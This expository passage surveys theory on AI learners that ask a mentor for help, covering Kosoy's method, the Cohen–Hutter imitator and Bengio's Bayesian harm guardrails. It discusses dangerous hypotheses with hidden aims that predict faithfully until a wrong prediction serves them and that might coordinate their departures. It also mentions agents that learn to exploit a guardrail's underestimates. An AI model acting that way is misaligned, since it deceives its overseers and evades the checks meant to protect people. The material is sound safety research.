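Sayedi and colleagues compare this with a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try every floor in turn. With two, you can drop the first at wide intervals and use the second only on the floors in between, which takes about 14 drops for 100 floors.

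Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible trade-off for any class of rules. For a finite list, they show that mistakes and questions together number at most the largest $t$ for which

$$\binom{t}{0}+\binom{t}{1}+\dots+\binom{t}{k+1} \;\le\; N.$$

Rules with a single cut-off, like the doctor's maximum dose, reach this limit exactly. For $N = 2^{20}$ the two formulas give:

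| Mistakes allowed | Questions, by the simpler formula | Mistakes and questions together, by the sharper one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 1,447 |
| 3 | 128 | 71 |
| 9 | 40 | 21 |
| 20 | none needed | 20 |

By the sharper formula, a learner can go from twenty mistakes to nine by asking about twelve questions, but going from one mistake to none takes more than a million. If a question costs a dollar, preventing the last mistake is worthwhile only if that mistake would cost more than about a million dollars. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) similarly describes the framework of Li and colleagues, when the learner sees every label, as the case in which an error has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. Infinite loss may be a reasonable assumption for some catastrophes, but not for ordinary errors.

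Sayedi and colleagues' general method has to count every surviving hypothesis, which no machine can do for a long list, so they also give fast methods for particular kinds of rule. Suppose there are 40 possible warning signs, and the right verdict is "refuse" exactly when a serious one is present. The learner keeps track of the unknown signs, those it can't yet classify as serious or harmless. If it sees no sign it knows to be serious, it refuses when it sees two or more unknown signs and asks when it sees exactly one. Each mistaken refusal shows that at least two unknown signs are harmless, and each answer settles one. The learner therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, and if it makes $M$ mistakes, it asks at most $40 - 2M$ questions.

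All of this learner's mistakes are needless refusals. If only wrong approvals can be catastrophic, it avoids catastrophe by asking at most 40 questions. In many real decisions, refusing isn't always safe either. Refusing a drug, for example, can also kill the patient.

### Somebody has to notice the mistake

In the 2008 framework, the learner sees a label only when it asks, whereas Sayedi and colleagues assume that it sees the correct label after every case. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that later work on trading mistakes against abstentions also makes this assumption.

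The proof for one mistake needs only the answers to the learner's questions and a report when the learner errs, not all of those labels. To report errors, the mentor has to check every decision, as with the corrections described earlier. So the number of questions falls from a million to about 2,000 partly because the mentor answers less and checks more.

The saving also requires that the one mistake be survivable. If a learner's mistakes could be catastrophic, the first row of the table applies unless something limits which mistakes it can make.

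### One exception can make the questions endless

The counts so far assume realizability. Zhang and Chaudhuri also examine the setting where the best rule on the list is wrong in up to $\ell$ cases. In their most extreme example, the list contains just one rule. A learner that knew the rule was always right would never need to ask. But if the rule may have one exception, a learner that must make no mistakes has to ask about every new case until the exception turns up, which may never happen.

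More generally, if the learner may make fewer than $\ell$ mistakes, no finite number of questions is always enough. If it may make $k \ge \ell$ mistakes and has $N$ hypotheses, then

$$e\,(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1-\ell)}$$

questions and mistakes suffice, where $e \approx 2.718$. For $N = 2^{20}$ and one possible exception, that is about 5.7 million with one mistake allowed, 8,350 with two and 435 with four.

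This matters for human values because people who write down a standard rarely think of every exception. A designer can expand the list to include rules with exceptions, but the learner then has to rule out each possible exception as a separate hypothesis. If the learner must make no mistakes, even a small doubt about the list leads to an unlimited number of questions, whereas a learner allowed a few more mistakes than there are exceptions still finishes.

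### When most cases are ordinary

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder setting than one in which an adversary picks every case. Ordinary cases come at random from a fixed source, and an adversary can insert any number of unusual ones. The labels are always right, but the learner never finds out which cases were inserted. Mistakes count on every case, while abstentions count only on ordinary ones, so the learner can abstain on inserted cases without penalty.

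The bounds allow an infinite set of rules and depend on its VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest group of cases on which the rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. For rules with a single cut-off, $d = 1$, because no such rule can approve a high dose and refuse a lower one.

If the learner knows the source of the ordinary cases, then for any number $\beta > 0$ it can keep to

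$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad \text{expected abstentions on ordinary cases} \le \frac{2T}{\beta}$$

over $T$ decisions. For a cut-off rule, a million decisions and $\beta$ = one million, that is at most 48 mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions. This is a remarkable improvement on a million questions, but the formula can't bring the mistakes down to zero. It guarantees fewer than one mistake only when $\beta$ is below 1/3, and the other limit is then more than six times the total number of decisions.

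The trade-off is worse if the learner doesn't know the source. When the adversary fixes the unusual cases in advance, Blanchard and colleagues give a learner that makes on the order of $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $d\,T^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions on ordinary cases, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. For some classes, no learner can do substantially better. With a million decisions and $d = 1$, setting $\alpha = 1/2$ allows on the order of a thousand mistakes and a thousand abstentions. Keeping the number of mistakes bounded as $T$ grows means abstaining on the order of $T$ times.

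Leaving abstentions on unusual cases out of the count makes sense in the paper's main example, where a processor guesses which branch of a program to run and loses nothing by waiting when an attacker supplies the input. A value learner's mentor, however, has to answer every question, including those about unusual cases, so the number of human answers can be much larger than the number of abstentions these bounds count.

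### Asking only when danger could tip the balance

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, answered Christiano's example with a method that gives up the demand for no mistakes and keeps a demand for no dangerous ones. She assumes that there are only two actions, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis predicts the mentor's choice with certainty. Four further assumptions carry the argument:

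- The truth has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and the designer knows $\delta$. The learner discards all lighter hypotheses at the start.
- The dangerous hypotheses have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$, which the designer also knows.
- A predictor that uses only harmless hypotheses is safe, even if some of them are wrong.
- Asking the mentor instead of acting never makes a safe course of action unsafe.

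On each decision, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The learner then follows three rules:

1. If $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$, or if no survivor predicts 1, choose 0.
2. If $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$, or if no survivor predicts 0, choose 1.
3. Otherwise, ask the mentor and remove every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

Cohen explained why this is safe. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the hypotheses split 0.60 to 0.40. Even if all the dangerous weight is on the heavier side, the harmless hypotheses there weigh at least 0.55, which is still more than 0.40. A predictor without any dangerous hypotheses would make the same choice, and by assumption that choice is safe. At 0.52 to 0.48, the dangerous hypotheses could have decided the choice, so the learner asks.

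The number of questions follows in two steps. Let $P$ be the total weight of the survivors.

1. When the learner asks, the two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so neither weighs more than $(P+\varepsilon)/2$. Only one side survives the answer, and the amount by which $P$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ at least halves. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, $P$ is at most $2\varepsilon$.
2. Each remaining hypothesis weighs at least $\delta$, so at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$ are left. Every further question removes at least one.

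The total is at most about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon) + 2\varepsilon/\delta$, or $O(\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta)$ in Kosoy's notation, which ignores constant factors. The table gives the limits for a truth with a 1,000-bit description, so that $\delta = 2^{-1000}$. The last column assumes the same rate as before, one answer every 30 seconds for 2,000 hours a year.

| Dangerous weight relative to the truth, $\varepsilon/\delta$ | Questions | One person's time |
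|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000 | a day |
| $2^{10}$ | about 3,000 | three days |
| $2^{20}$ | about 2.1 million | nine years |
| $2^{100}$ | about $2.5\times10^{30}$ | $10^{25}$ years |

A learner that asked about every disagreement could need $2^{1000}$ questions in all four rows. The method saves no questions in Christiano's example, where every wrong hypothesis is dangerous, so $\varepsilon$ is almost 1. Since $\delta$ is $1/N$, the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ is about $N$.

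But the learner can make any number of ordinary mistakes. If the correct side is lighter by more than $\varepsilon$, the learner acts on the wrong prediction without asking, so no answer corrects it. The third assumption is that such mistakes are safe, and the result depends mostly on it. Kosoy said she would like a formal justification for it. In another comment she called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, turning off a backup power supply for maintenance might be acceptable under one hypothesis, and testing the main supply on the same day might be acceptable under another.

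Christiano accepted that the method settles how many questions are needed when the mentor is predictable. For a mentor who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of the ratio, because a dangerous hypothesis can then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. A ratio of $2^{10}$ would mean on the order of a million questions instead of a few thousand. Cohen was less sure that the method extends easily to such mentors, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

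Christiano also questioned whether waiting is always safe, because many systems might stop and wait at the same time. He doubted that an efficient system would run many hypotheses at once. If it normally runs only one, checking the rest could multiply the computation it needs by $\varepsilon/\delta$.

### How much could the dangerous hypotheses outweigh the truth?

Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. That requires a dangerous hypothesis only 100 bits shorter than the true one. If a model of the mentor takes a trillion bits, 100 bits is a ten-billionth of its length, and he saw no reason to expect the two lengths to match so closely.

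Cohen expected the difference to be in the opposite direction. The hypotheses at issue predict the mentor correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some other goal. Such a program has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to predict something else. Cohen argued that the part that computes the mentor's behaviour is itself a hypothesis and should be shorter than the whole program.

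Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of $\pi$. A dangerous hypothesis could be a short description of a process that works out a good model of the mentor, while the intended hypothesis states that model in full. Christiano added that if Cohen's argument worked, designers could use the shortest hypothesis that fits, without further protection. Cohen agreed and said he mainly expected this, but in case he was wrong, he worked on methods in which the learner asks for help.

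Christiano's reply refutes the general claim that a part must be shorter than the whole, but it doesn't show that dangerous hypotheses are shorter. He thought they clearly are in the limit, because very simple programs can describe whole worlds in which reasoning agents arise, but he was less certain about smaller models. Cohen doubted that specifying a hypothesis by way of such a world would take no extra bits.

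Kosoy first gave a different argument for a small ratio. Some dangerous hypotheses explain the learner's data as the output of a simulation run by agents with their own aims. She argued that such a hypothesis could greatly outweigh the true hypothesis only if it made the laws of physics easier to describe, in which case people probably would be living in a simulation. She later conceded that this was wrong. A hypothesis also has to specify where in its world the learner's data come from, and the simulation hypothesis can do this in fewer bits because simulators would pick the moments when a wrong prediction has great influence.

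She next proposed a prior that gives every hypothesis a generous allowance of bits for this part of its description, so that a hypothesis gains nothing by using fewer. Christiano was wary of relying on a better prior, since any remaining gap could favor dangerous hypotheses. Kosoy thought most flaws in a prior would raise or lower $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ together and leave their ratio much the same.

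Even a large ratio doesn't always mean many questions. Cohen pointed out that the learner needs only one question to rule out a single hypothesis with a thousand times the weight of the truth. Christiano answered that if a dangerous hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the truth, it can be extended into about $2^{100}$ versions that are still no longer than the truth. Versions that differ only in unused code make the same predictions, so one answer rules them all out. But the 100 extra bits can also make each version depart from the truth's predictions at a different time, and the learner may then need a separate question for each.

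Cohen thought the departures would not be spread out like that. Some moments offer much more influence than others, so many dangerous hypotheses should depart from the truth at the same time, and the same question would eliminate them. Spreading out their departures would exhaust the mentor, but that would benefit all of them together and none in particular. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought the hypotheses would probably manage to coordinate. Cohen replied that they never interact, and that any hypothesis that didn't hold back would gain as much from the others' restraint as those that did.

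Christiano thought someone should state and prove the assumption that errors cluster before relying on it. Cohen agreed, but suspected that it would be hard to formalise as anything more than a second assumption written in mathematics. Without the clustering assumption, the guarantee is the $\varepsilon/\delta$ one, in which every extra bit of advantage for the dangerous hypotheses doubles the number of questions. One person answering for a year can cover an advantage of about 17 bits, and a thousand people can cover about 27. Nobody can yet estimate the lengths of two trillion-bit programs to within 27 bits.

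## What does a Bayesian learner that asks for help guarantee, and at what price?

Kosoy's method requires hypotheses that predict the mentor's every choice with certainty, so that one wrong prediction refutes a hypothesis. Most people are less predictable than that. A travel agent might send the same client to a Michelin-starred restaurant on two nights out of three, and no single choice of hers would refute either "one night in three" or "two nights in three". *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which started the exchange between Christiano, Cohen and Kosoy, deals with mentors like this.

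The learner in the 2022 paper, called the imitator, tries to choose each action with the same probability as the mentor would. Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. In the 2022 paper, the environment never restarts and can respond to actions in any way, and the mentor's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far. The paper assumes only realizability, which means that the imitator's prior gives a positive weight $w$ to the true hypothesis about the mentor.

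### How the imitator decides when to ask

In each round the imitator does three things.

1. It ranks the hypotheses by their current weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the mentor, who then picks the action.

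The imitator updates its weights only when the mentor has picked the action, because its own choices contain no evidence about the mentor.

Suppose it has three hypotheses about whether a doctor will approve a dose.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of approving | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the imitator drops hypothesis C. It approves with probability 0.8, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps C, so the lowest probability of approving falls to 0.1 and it asks with probability 0.8. An ordinary mixture would approve with probability 0.835 whichever hypothesis was true.

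As long as the truth is among the kept hypotheses, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the mentor would be. So if the mentor would never take some action, the imitator never takes it either. Cohen and colleagues proposed the imitator in 2024 as the base policy for a KL-penalised optimiser because of this property. They knew of no other agent that asks for help and has been proved to have it.

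Everything therefore depends on keeping the truth. According to Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper, the imitator keeps it in every round, forever, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million, that is 99 per cent. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger suggested this might fail if a group of hypotheses with hidden aims predicted the mentor perfectly until the truth had dropped out of the set, then all erred together. Cohen answered that this doesn't happen if $\alpha$ is low enough. Hypotheses that predict the same as the truth take no weight from it, so the group can't remove the truth from the set while making the same predictions.

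### The limit on questions

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks in round $t$, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, but the theorem doesn't limit the total number of questions. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would sum to about 2.6 over all rounds, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million rounds and would never stop asking.

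The formula comes from a chain of inequalities, each of which adds a factor.

1. Take the weighted average of the $n$ heaviest hypotheses. Over all the choices the learner sees, its expected total squared error is at most $6/w + 3$. For the full mixture the limit would be of order $\ln(1/w)$. It is much higher here because the truth may be too light to be among the top $n$, and the heavier hypotheses can go wrong one at a time.
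2. Adding the $n$th hypothesis turns the average of the top $n-1$ into the average of the top $n$. If that hypothesis holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the weight, its error can't exceed the errors of the two averages by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Squaring gives a limit of $\alpha^{-2}(24/w+12)$.
3. At most $1/\alpha$ hypotheses pass the threshold, since the lightest of $n$ hypotheses can't hold more than $1/n$ of their weight. Adding up their errors gives $\alpha^{-3}(24/w+12)$.
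4. The probability of asking is a sum of gaps over the actions, which brings in the factor $|A|$. The imitator sees the mentor's choice only with probability $\theta_t$, so the limit on squared disagreement becomes a limit on $\theta_t \times \theta_t^2$.

The price is worse than the cube suggests, because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$. To keep the chance of losing the truth below $\delta$, the designer sets $\alpha = \delta w$, and the limit becomes about

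$$\frac{24\,|A|}{\delta^3 w^4}.$$

Every extra bit in the description of the truth therefore multiplies the limit by 16. With two actions, $\delta$ of 1 per cent and a truth that takes 20 bits to describe, the limit is about $6\times10^{31}$. Christiano's example shows that one factor of $1/w$, which doubles the limit for each bit, is unavoidable in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues call their derivation of the bound circuitous and don't know whether the other three factors of $1/w$ are necessary.

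They suggest softening it by having the imitator ask in each of the first $N$ rounds and the designer then treat the resulting weights as the prior. The truth's weight nearly doubles in a round where half of the hypotheses confidently predict the wrong action, but it barely changes if the hypotheses go wrong one at a time. Even if this raises the truth's weight to one half, the formula still gives about a billion for two actions and $\delta$ of 1 per cent.

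### What stays unlikely

The theorems about disasters assume that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way no matter who picked it. If clients answer an email differently because they know a program wrote it, no imitator can reproduce what would have happened with the mentor.

Under this assumption, and as long as the imitator retains the true hypothesis, Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence from the imitator's distribution over sequences of events to the mentor's, which is the direction that matters for safety. The bound on the total divergence over $t$ rounds grows with $t^{2/3}$, so the average per round shrinks to zero.

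Theorem 5 is about bad events. In any round, the imitator takes an action on its own with at most the mentor's probability, and asking adds at most $\theta_t$ times that probability. The total is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the mentor's. Multiplying these factors over all the rounds limits how much likelier any course of events can become. Let $p$ be the probability that the event would happen within $t$ rounds if the mentor always acted, $q$ the probability that it happens under the imitator with the truth still in the set, and $S$ the right-hand side of Theorem 1. The proof leads to

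$$q\,\exp\!\left(-t^{2/3}\,(S/q)^{1/3}\right)\;\le\; p.$$

As $p$ goes to zero, so does $q$. Unlike the loss bounds for Solomonoff's predictor, the theorem does not assume a maximum loss. Cohen and colleagues use the mentor's behaviour as the guide to how bad an event could be. People tolerate a one in ten chance of some events, but they keep the chance of most devastating ones below 1 per cent. An event that the mentor would never cause may be arbitrarily bad.

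$S$ is a billion when the truth already has half of the weight. With that value, over 1,000 rounds, the inequality constrains $q$ only if $p$ is below about $10^{-43{,}000}$. Theorem 5 is therefore of no practical use for events of ordinary probability, though an event that the mentor would never cause remains impossible.

Part of the weakness comes from the factor $1+\theta_t$. When the imitator is certain to ask, the mentor picks the action and the true factor is 1, but the proof uses 2. Christiano asked whether one could show that the imitator's chance of catastrophe is at most slightly higher than the mentor's. Cohen thought so but had no proof, and was 75 per cent confident that the problem was the proof technique and not the algorithm.

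Using the mentor as the standard also has drawbacks. The imitator would cause the same disasters as the mentor. And if the mentor would almost never find a cure for a disease, the theorem implies that the imitator is unlikely to find one, just as it is unlikely to cause an equally rare catastrophe.

### Half a million hypotheses and three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the imitator on a small simulated problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she says yes or no to four features: many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic interior. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A hypothesis about her consists of twelve such probabilities, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ hypotheses. There are 17 actions, one for each of the 16 combinations of answers and one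 for doing nothing.

A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the set the client wants. A client who always wants a restaurant with a star quits after a single recommendation without one.

The researchers set $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client ever quit. In five steps out of eight, no client needs a restaurant and every hypothesis predicts that the agent does nothing, which leaves about 12,288 recommendations per run. The imitator asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of them.

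In one run, for example, the hypotheses kept after 1,000 steps gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 that the agent would ask for a star and a photogenic interior, but neither of the other features, for the second client. The true probability was 0.22. The imitator used the lowest value, 0.11. The lowest probabilities for all the possible recommendations added up to 0.37, so it asked about that client the remaining 63 per cent of the time.

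To compare this with Theorem 1 we need the prior weight of the truth. The recorded weights imply that every hypothesis started equal. After the agent had said yes to one feature 44 times in a row, the weights for 1/3 and 2/3 relative to "always" were exactly $(1/3)^{44}$ and $(2/3)^{44}$, with no other factor from the prior. So $w$ is 1/531,441, and

$$17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2\times10^{50}.$$

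Theorem 1 implies that the expected number of questions in $t$ rounds is at most $t^{2/3}S^{1/3}$, which is smaller than $t$ only when $t$ exceeds $S$. For this problem, the theorem allows the learner to ask a question in every round for about the first $2\times10^{50}$ rounds.

Some of the gap arises because the proof uses a loose bound. Step 3 of the derivation allows for $10^{14}$ hypotheses above the threshold, but this problem has only 531,441 hypotheses in total. Using that total instead lowers the limit to about $10^{42}$.

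Most of the rest comes from the structure of the problem. A rival that is wrong about one feature drops out when the evidence against it reaches $10^{14}$ to one, or 46.5 bits. If the true probability is 1/3 and the rival assigns 2/3, each answer adds a third of a bit of evidence on average, so the rival lasts for about 140 answers. The same answers test all four features, so three clients need around 420 answers, close to the 487 in the experiment. By this estimate, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ to $10^{-28}$ would roughly double that number, whereas the limit in Theorem 1 would rise by a factor of $10^{42}$.

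### Would a richer list behave as well?

None of the hypotheses about the travel agent can change over time. The 2022 paper offers a list of all programs as one possible choice, and that list includes many hypotheses that change, such as rivals that match the mentor until a particular round.

Suppose the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe. To limit the chance of losing it to 1 per cent, the designer sets $\alpha$ to about $2^{-1007}$. Suppose also that the mentor's answers have already given the truth nearly all of the weight. A rival can match the truth with one exception, "in round $t$, take action $a$". Specifying $t$ takes about 50 bits for any of the first $10^{15}$ rounds, and the whole exception might take 100. The rival's weight would then be about $2^{-100}$, far above the threshold.

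Each round has such a rival for every action, and each rival gives all the other actions a probability of zero. The lowest probability for every action is therefore zero, so the imitator asks for help. The answer removes the rivals for that round but not those for the next. At one round per second, the imitator would ask every second for more than 30 million years. With this list of hypotheses and this $\alpha$, the huge number of questions is not an artefact of the proof.

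A higher $\alpha$ avoids this. If the truth has half of the weight after pre-training, the designer can set $\alpha$ to 0.005, and rivals that are 7 or more bits longer than the truth drop out at once. But the designer can't tell from the mentor's answers how much weight the truth has, because a rival that will err only later fits them equally well. If such a rival is 20 bits shorter than the truth, an imitator with an $\alpha$ of 0.005 discards the truth. The number of questions the imitator needs then depends on how far dangerous hypotheses outweigh the truth, as it does for Kosoy's method.

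### A veto instead of a question

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same set of hypotheses to check actions that another system proposes. Each hypothesis predicts the data and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if any kept hypothesis gives a probability of harm above a limit $C$.

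They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong if the right member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the right member's.

The committee has to include the truth, and the proof that it does is short. Let $w_t$ be the truth's weight after $t$ observations.

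1. Each observation multiplies $1/w_t$ by the probability that the mixture gave it, divided by the probability that the truth gave it. Averaged over what the truth generates, this factor is at most 1. For example, if the truth gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the mixture gives it 0.8, heads multiplies $1/w_t$ by 1.6 and tails multiplies it by 0.4. The average is exactly 1.
2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a one in $\lambda$ chance of ever reaching $\lambda$ times its starting value. This is Ville's inequality. In the paper's comparison, a stock that never rises on average can't offer investors a better than 1 per cent chance of multiplying their money by 100.
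3. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth's weight never falls below $\delta w$.
4. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, the truth then stays in the kept set, and the highest probability of harm in the set is at least the true one:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{truth}) \;\le\; \max_{i\,\in\,\text{kept set}} P(\text{harm}\mid i).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every proposed action at every time. The data need not come from a fixed source, so the agent's own actions can influence them.

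The truth's prior weight, $w$, enters in step 4. If $w$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1 per cent, $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-8}$, so a hypothesis with a hundred-millionth of the weight can block an action. A simpler version of the bound shows the dependence on $w$ directly. It is the largest product of any hypothesis's weight and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by $\delta w$. With the same numbers, a hypothesis that has a millionth of the weight and predicts certain harm gives a bound of 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

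A better proof of step 3 can't allow a much higher $\alpha$ either. In one of the paper's examples, the truth gives the first observation probability $\delta$, a rival gives it probability 1, and the two agree on everything afterwards. If the truth's starting weight $w$ is small, then with probability $\delta$ that observation occurs and the truth's weight stays near $\delta w$ forever.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data from a fixed source. Eventually, the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and probability of harm predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. This avoids choosing $\alpha$, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed. It also requires that any two hypotheses predict different data.

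Hypotheses about values often fail that requirement. One hypothesis might count an outcome as harmful if harm has occurred, and another only if the system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the data can't distinguish them. If $\alpha$ is low enough, the kept set very probably contains both, so the guardrail can block an action that would tamper with the records even if the data include no tampering. But it must also block harmless actions that any mistaken hypothesis classifies as harmful, if that hypothesis fits the data equally well. With the list of all programs and an $\alpha$ of $2^{-1007}$, the guardrail would block practically any action, because some hypothesis in the set would classify it as harmful.

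### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten levers (a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines). Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list specifies which features earn reward. A lever's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start.

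If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best lever, about 4.1. The agent favours levers with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with its safety. A game also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each of several guardrails and values of $C$.

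| Guardrail | Rejects a lever if the chance of an explosion exceeds $C$ according to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | the true list | almost no deaths for small $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Average | the weighted average of all the lists | no deaths for small $C$, frequent deaths for larger $C$ |
| Cautious, $\alpha$ near 0 | the most pessimistic list in a large set | few deaths and little reward |
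| Cautious, $\alpha$ near 1 | the most pessimistic list in a tiny set | frequent deaths |

For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious guardrail did about as well as the average one, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as restrictive as the cautious one with a low $\alpha$.

A guarantee of 99 per cent would need an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-5}$, and above roughly 0.001 there is no guarantee. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the guardrail starts with only 100 of the 1,024 lists, although it has no evidence against the others. The agent was therefore nearly useless at the values of $\alpha$ that gave a real guarantee. At the start, the cautious guardrail has to allow for the possibility that all ten features add to the reward. If they did, a typical lever, which has five features, would have an average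 reward of five and would explode more often than not. The agent can't find out that this possibility is false without pulling levers.

Even the informed guardrail failed at $C = 0.1$, because $C$ limits the risk of each action separately. Twenty-five actions with a 10 per cent risk each give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. If the total risk is bounded by the sum of the separate risks, limiting it to at most 1 per cent over a million actions requires $C = 10^{-8}$.

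The researchers also measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for levers with a true risk of 50 per cent, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall figure came from less dangerous levers, so it would be a misleading measure of safety.

### What both methods take for granted

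Both methods assume realizability, and Bengio and colleagues show what can happen without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. Each toss changes the odds by a factor of nine. After 100 tosses, a typical surplus of ten heads or tails puts the odds at about 3.5 billion to one in favour of one hypothesis, yet which hypothesis is favoured keeps changing forever. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator would be safe if the best approximation among its hypotheses rarely caused bad events, but they don't prove it.

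The designer also needs a usable estimate of $w$. Cohen and colleagues say they have no general advice on estimating it, because the estimate depends entirely on the prior. If the truth is 10 bits longer than the designer believed, an $\alpha$ meant to give a 1 per cent risk of losing the truth gives no guarantee. If the designer lowers $\alpha$ by 10 bits to be safe, the limit on questions rises by a factor of about a billion, and many more pessimistic hypotheses constrain the guardrail.

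The experiments list every hypothesis, which is computationally feasible for 1,024 or 531,441 of them but not for $2^{1000}$. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the tests as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations. The 2024 paper suggests training a neural network to estimate the posterior, which is the hypotheses' weights given the data. It adds that finding the kept set is much harder, because the set includes hypotheses with very little weight. An agent could also learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates, and the paper leaves open how to correct for such errors.

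### Attempts to build something similar

Using a handful of trained networks in place of the kept set takes less computation. In a 2019 experiment that Cohen and colleagues describe, Menda and colleagues had an imitator defer to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, and found that this made the imitator more robust in an environment that restarts. A few networks can agree by accident, so their agreement doesn't show that every plausible hypothesis agrees.

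The most ambitious attempt to extend the harm bound is a design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system that keeps a Bayesian posterior over theories, favouring those that fit the data and have short descriptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a network to approximate the posterior and use its predictions of harm as a guardrail. The training would not reward the network for the consequences of its predictions.

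The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous network. Suppose that at most a share $R$ of all possible networks with a similar training loss are dangerous, and that training raises this share by at most a factor of $C_{\text{bad}}$. The chance is then at most $C_{\text{bad}}R$. If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, it would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a dangerous network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because the training never favours such a pattern. They support both claims with arguments rather than measurements, and part of the design is still a list of requirements.

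This approach doesn't need an estimate of $w$, but it gives up the protection that $w$ provided. It defines safety relative to the posterior's average prediction, with margins for approximation error, rather than relative to the truth. If a hypothesis with 1 per cent of the weight predicts certain harm and the others predict none, the average predicted probability of harm is 1 per cent, and a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit would allow the action. The 2024 guardrail would block it if that hypothesis was in the kept set. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves out harm from honest mistakes due to missing data, such as harm to the hospital's first patient with the rare disorder.

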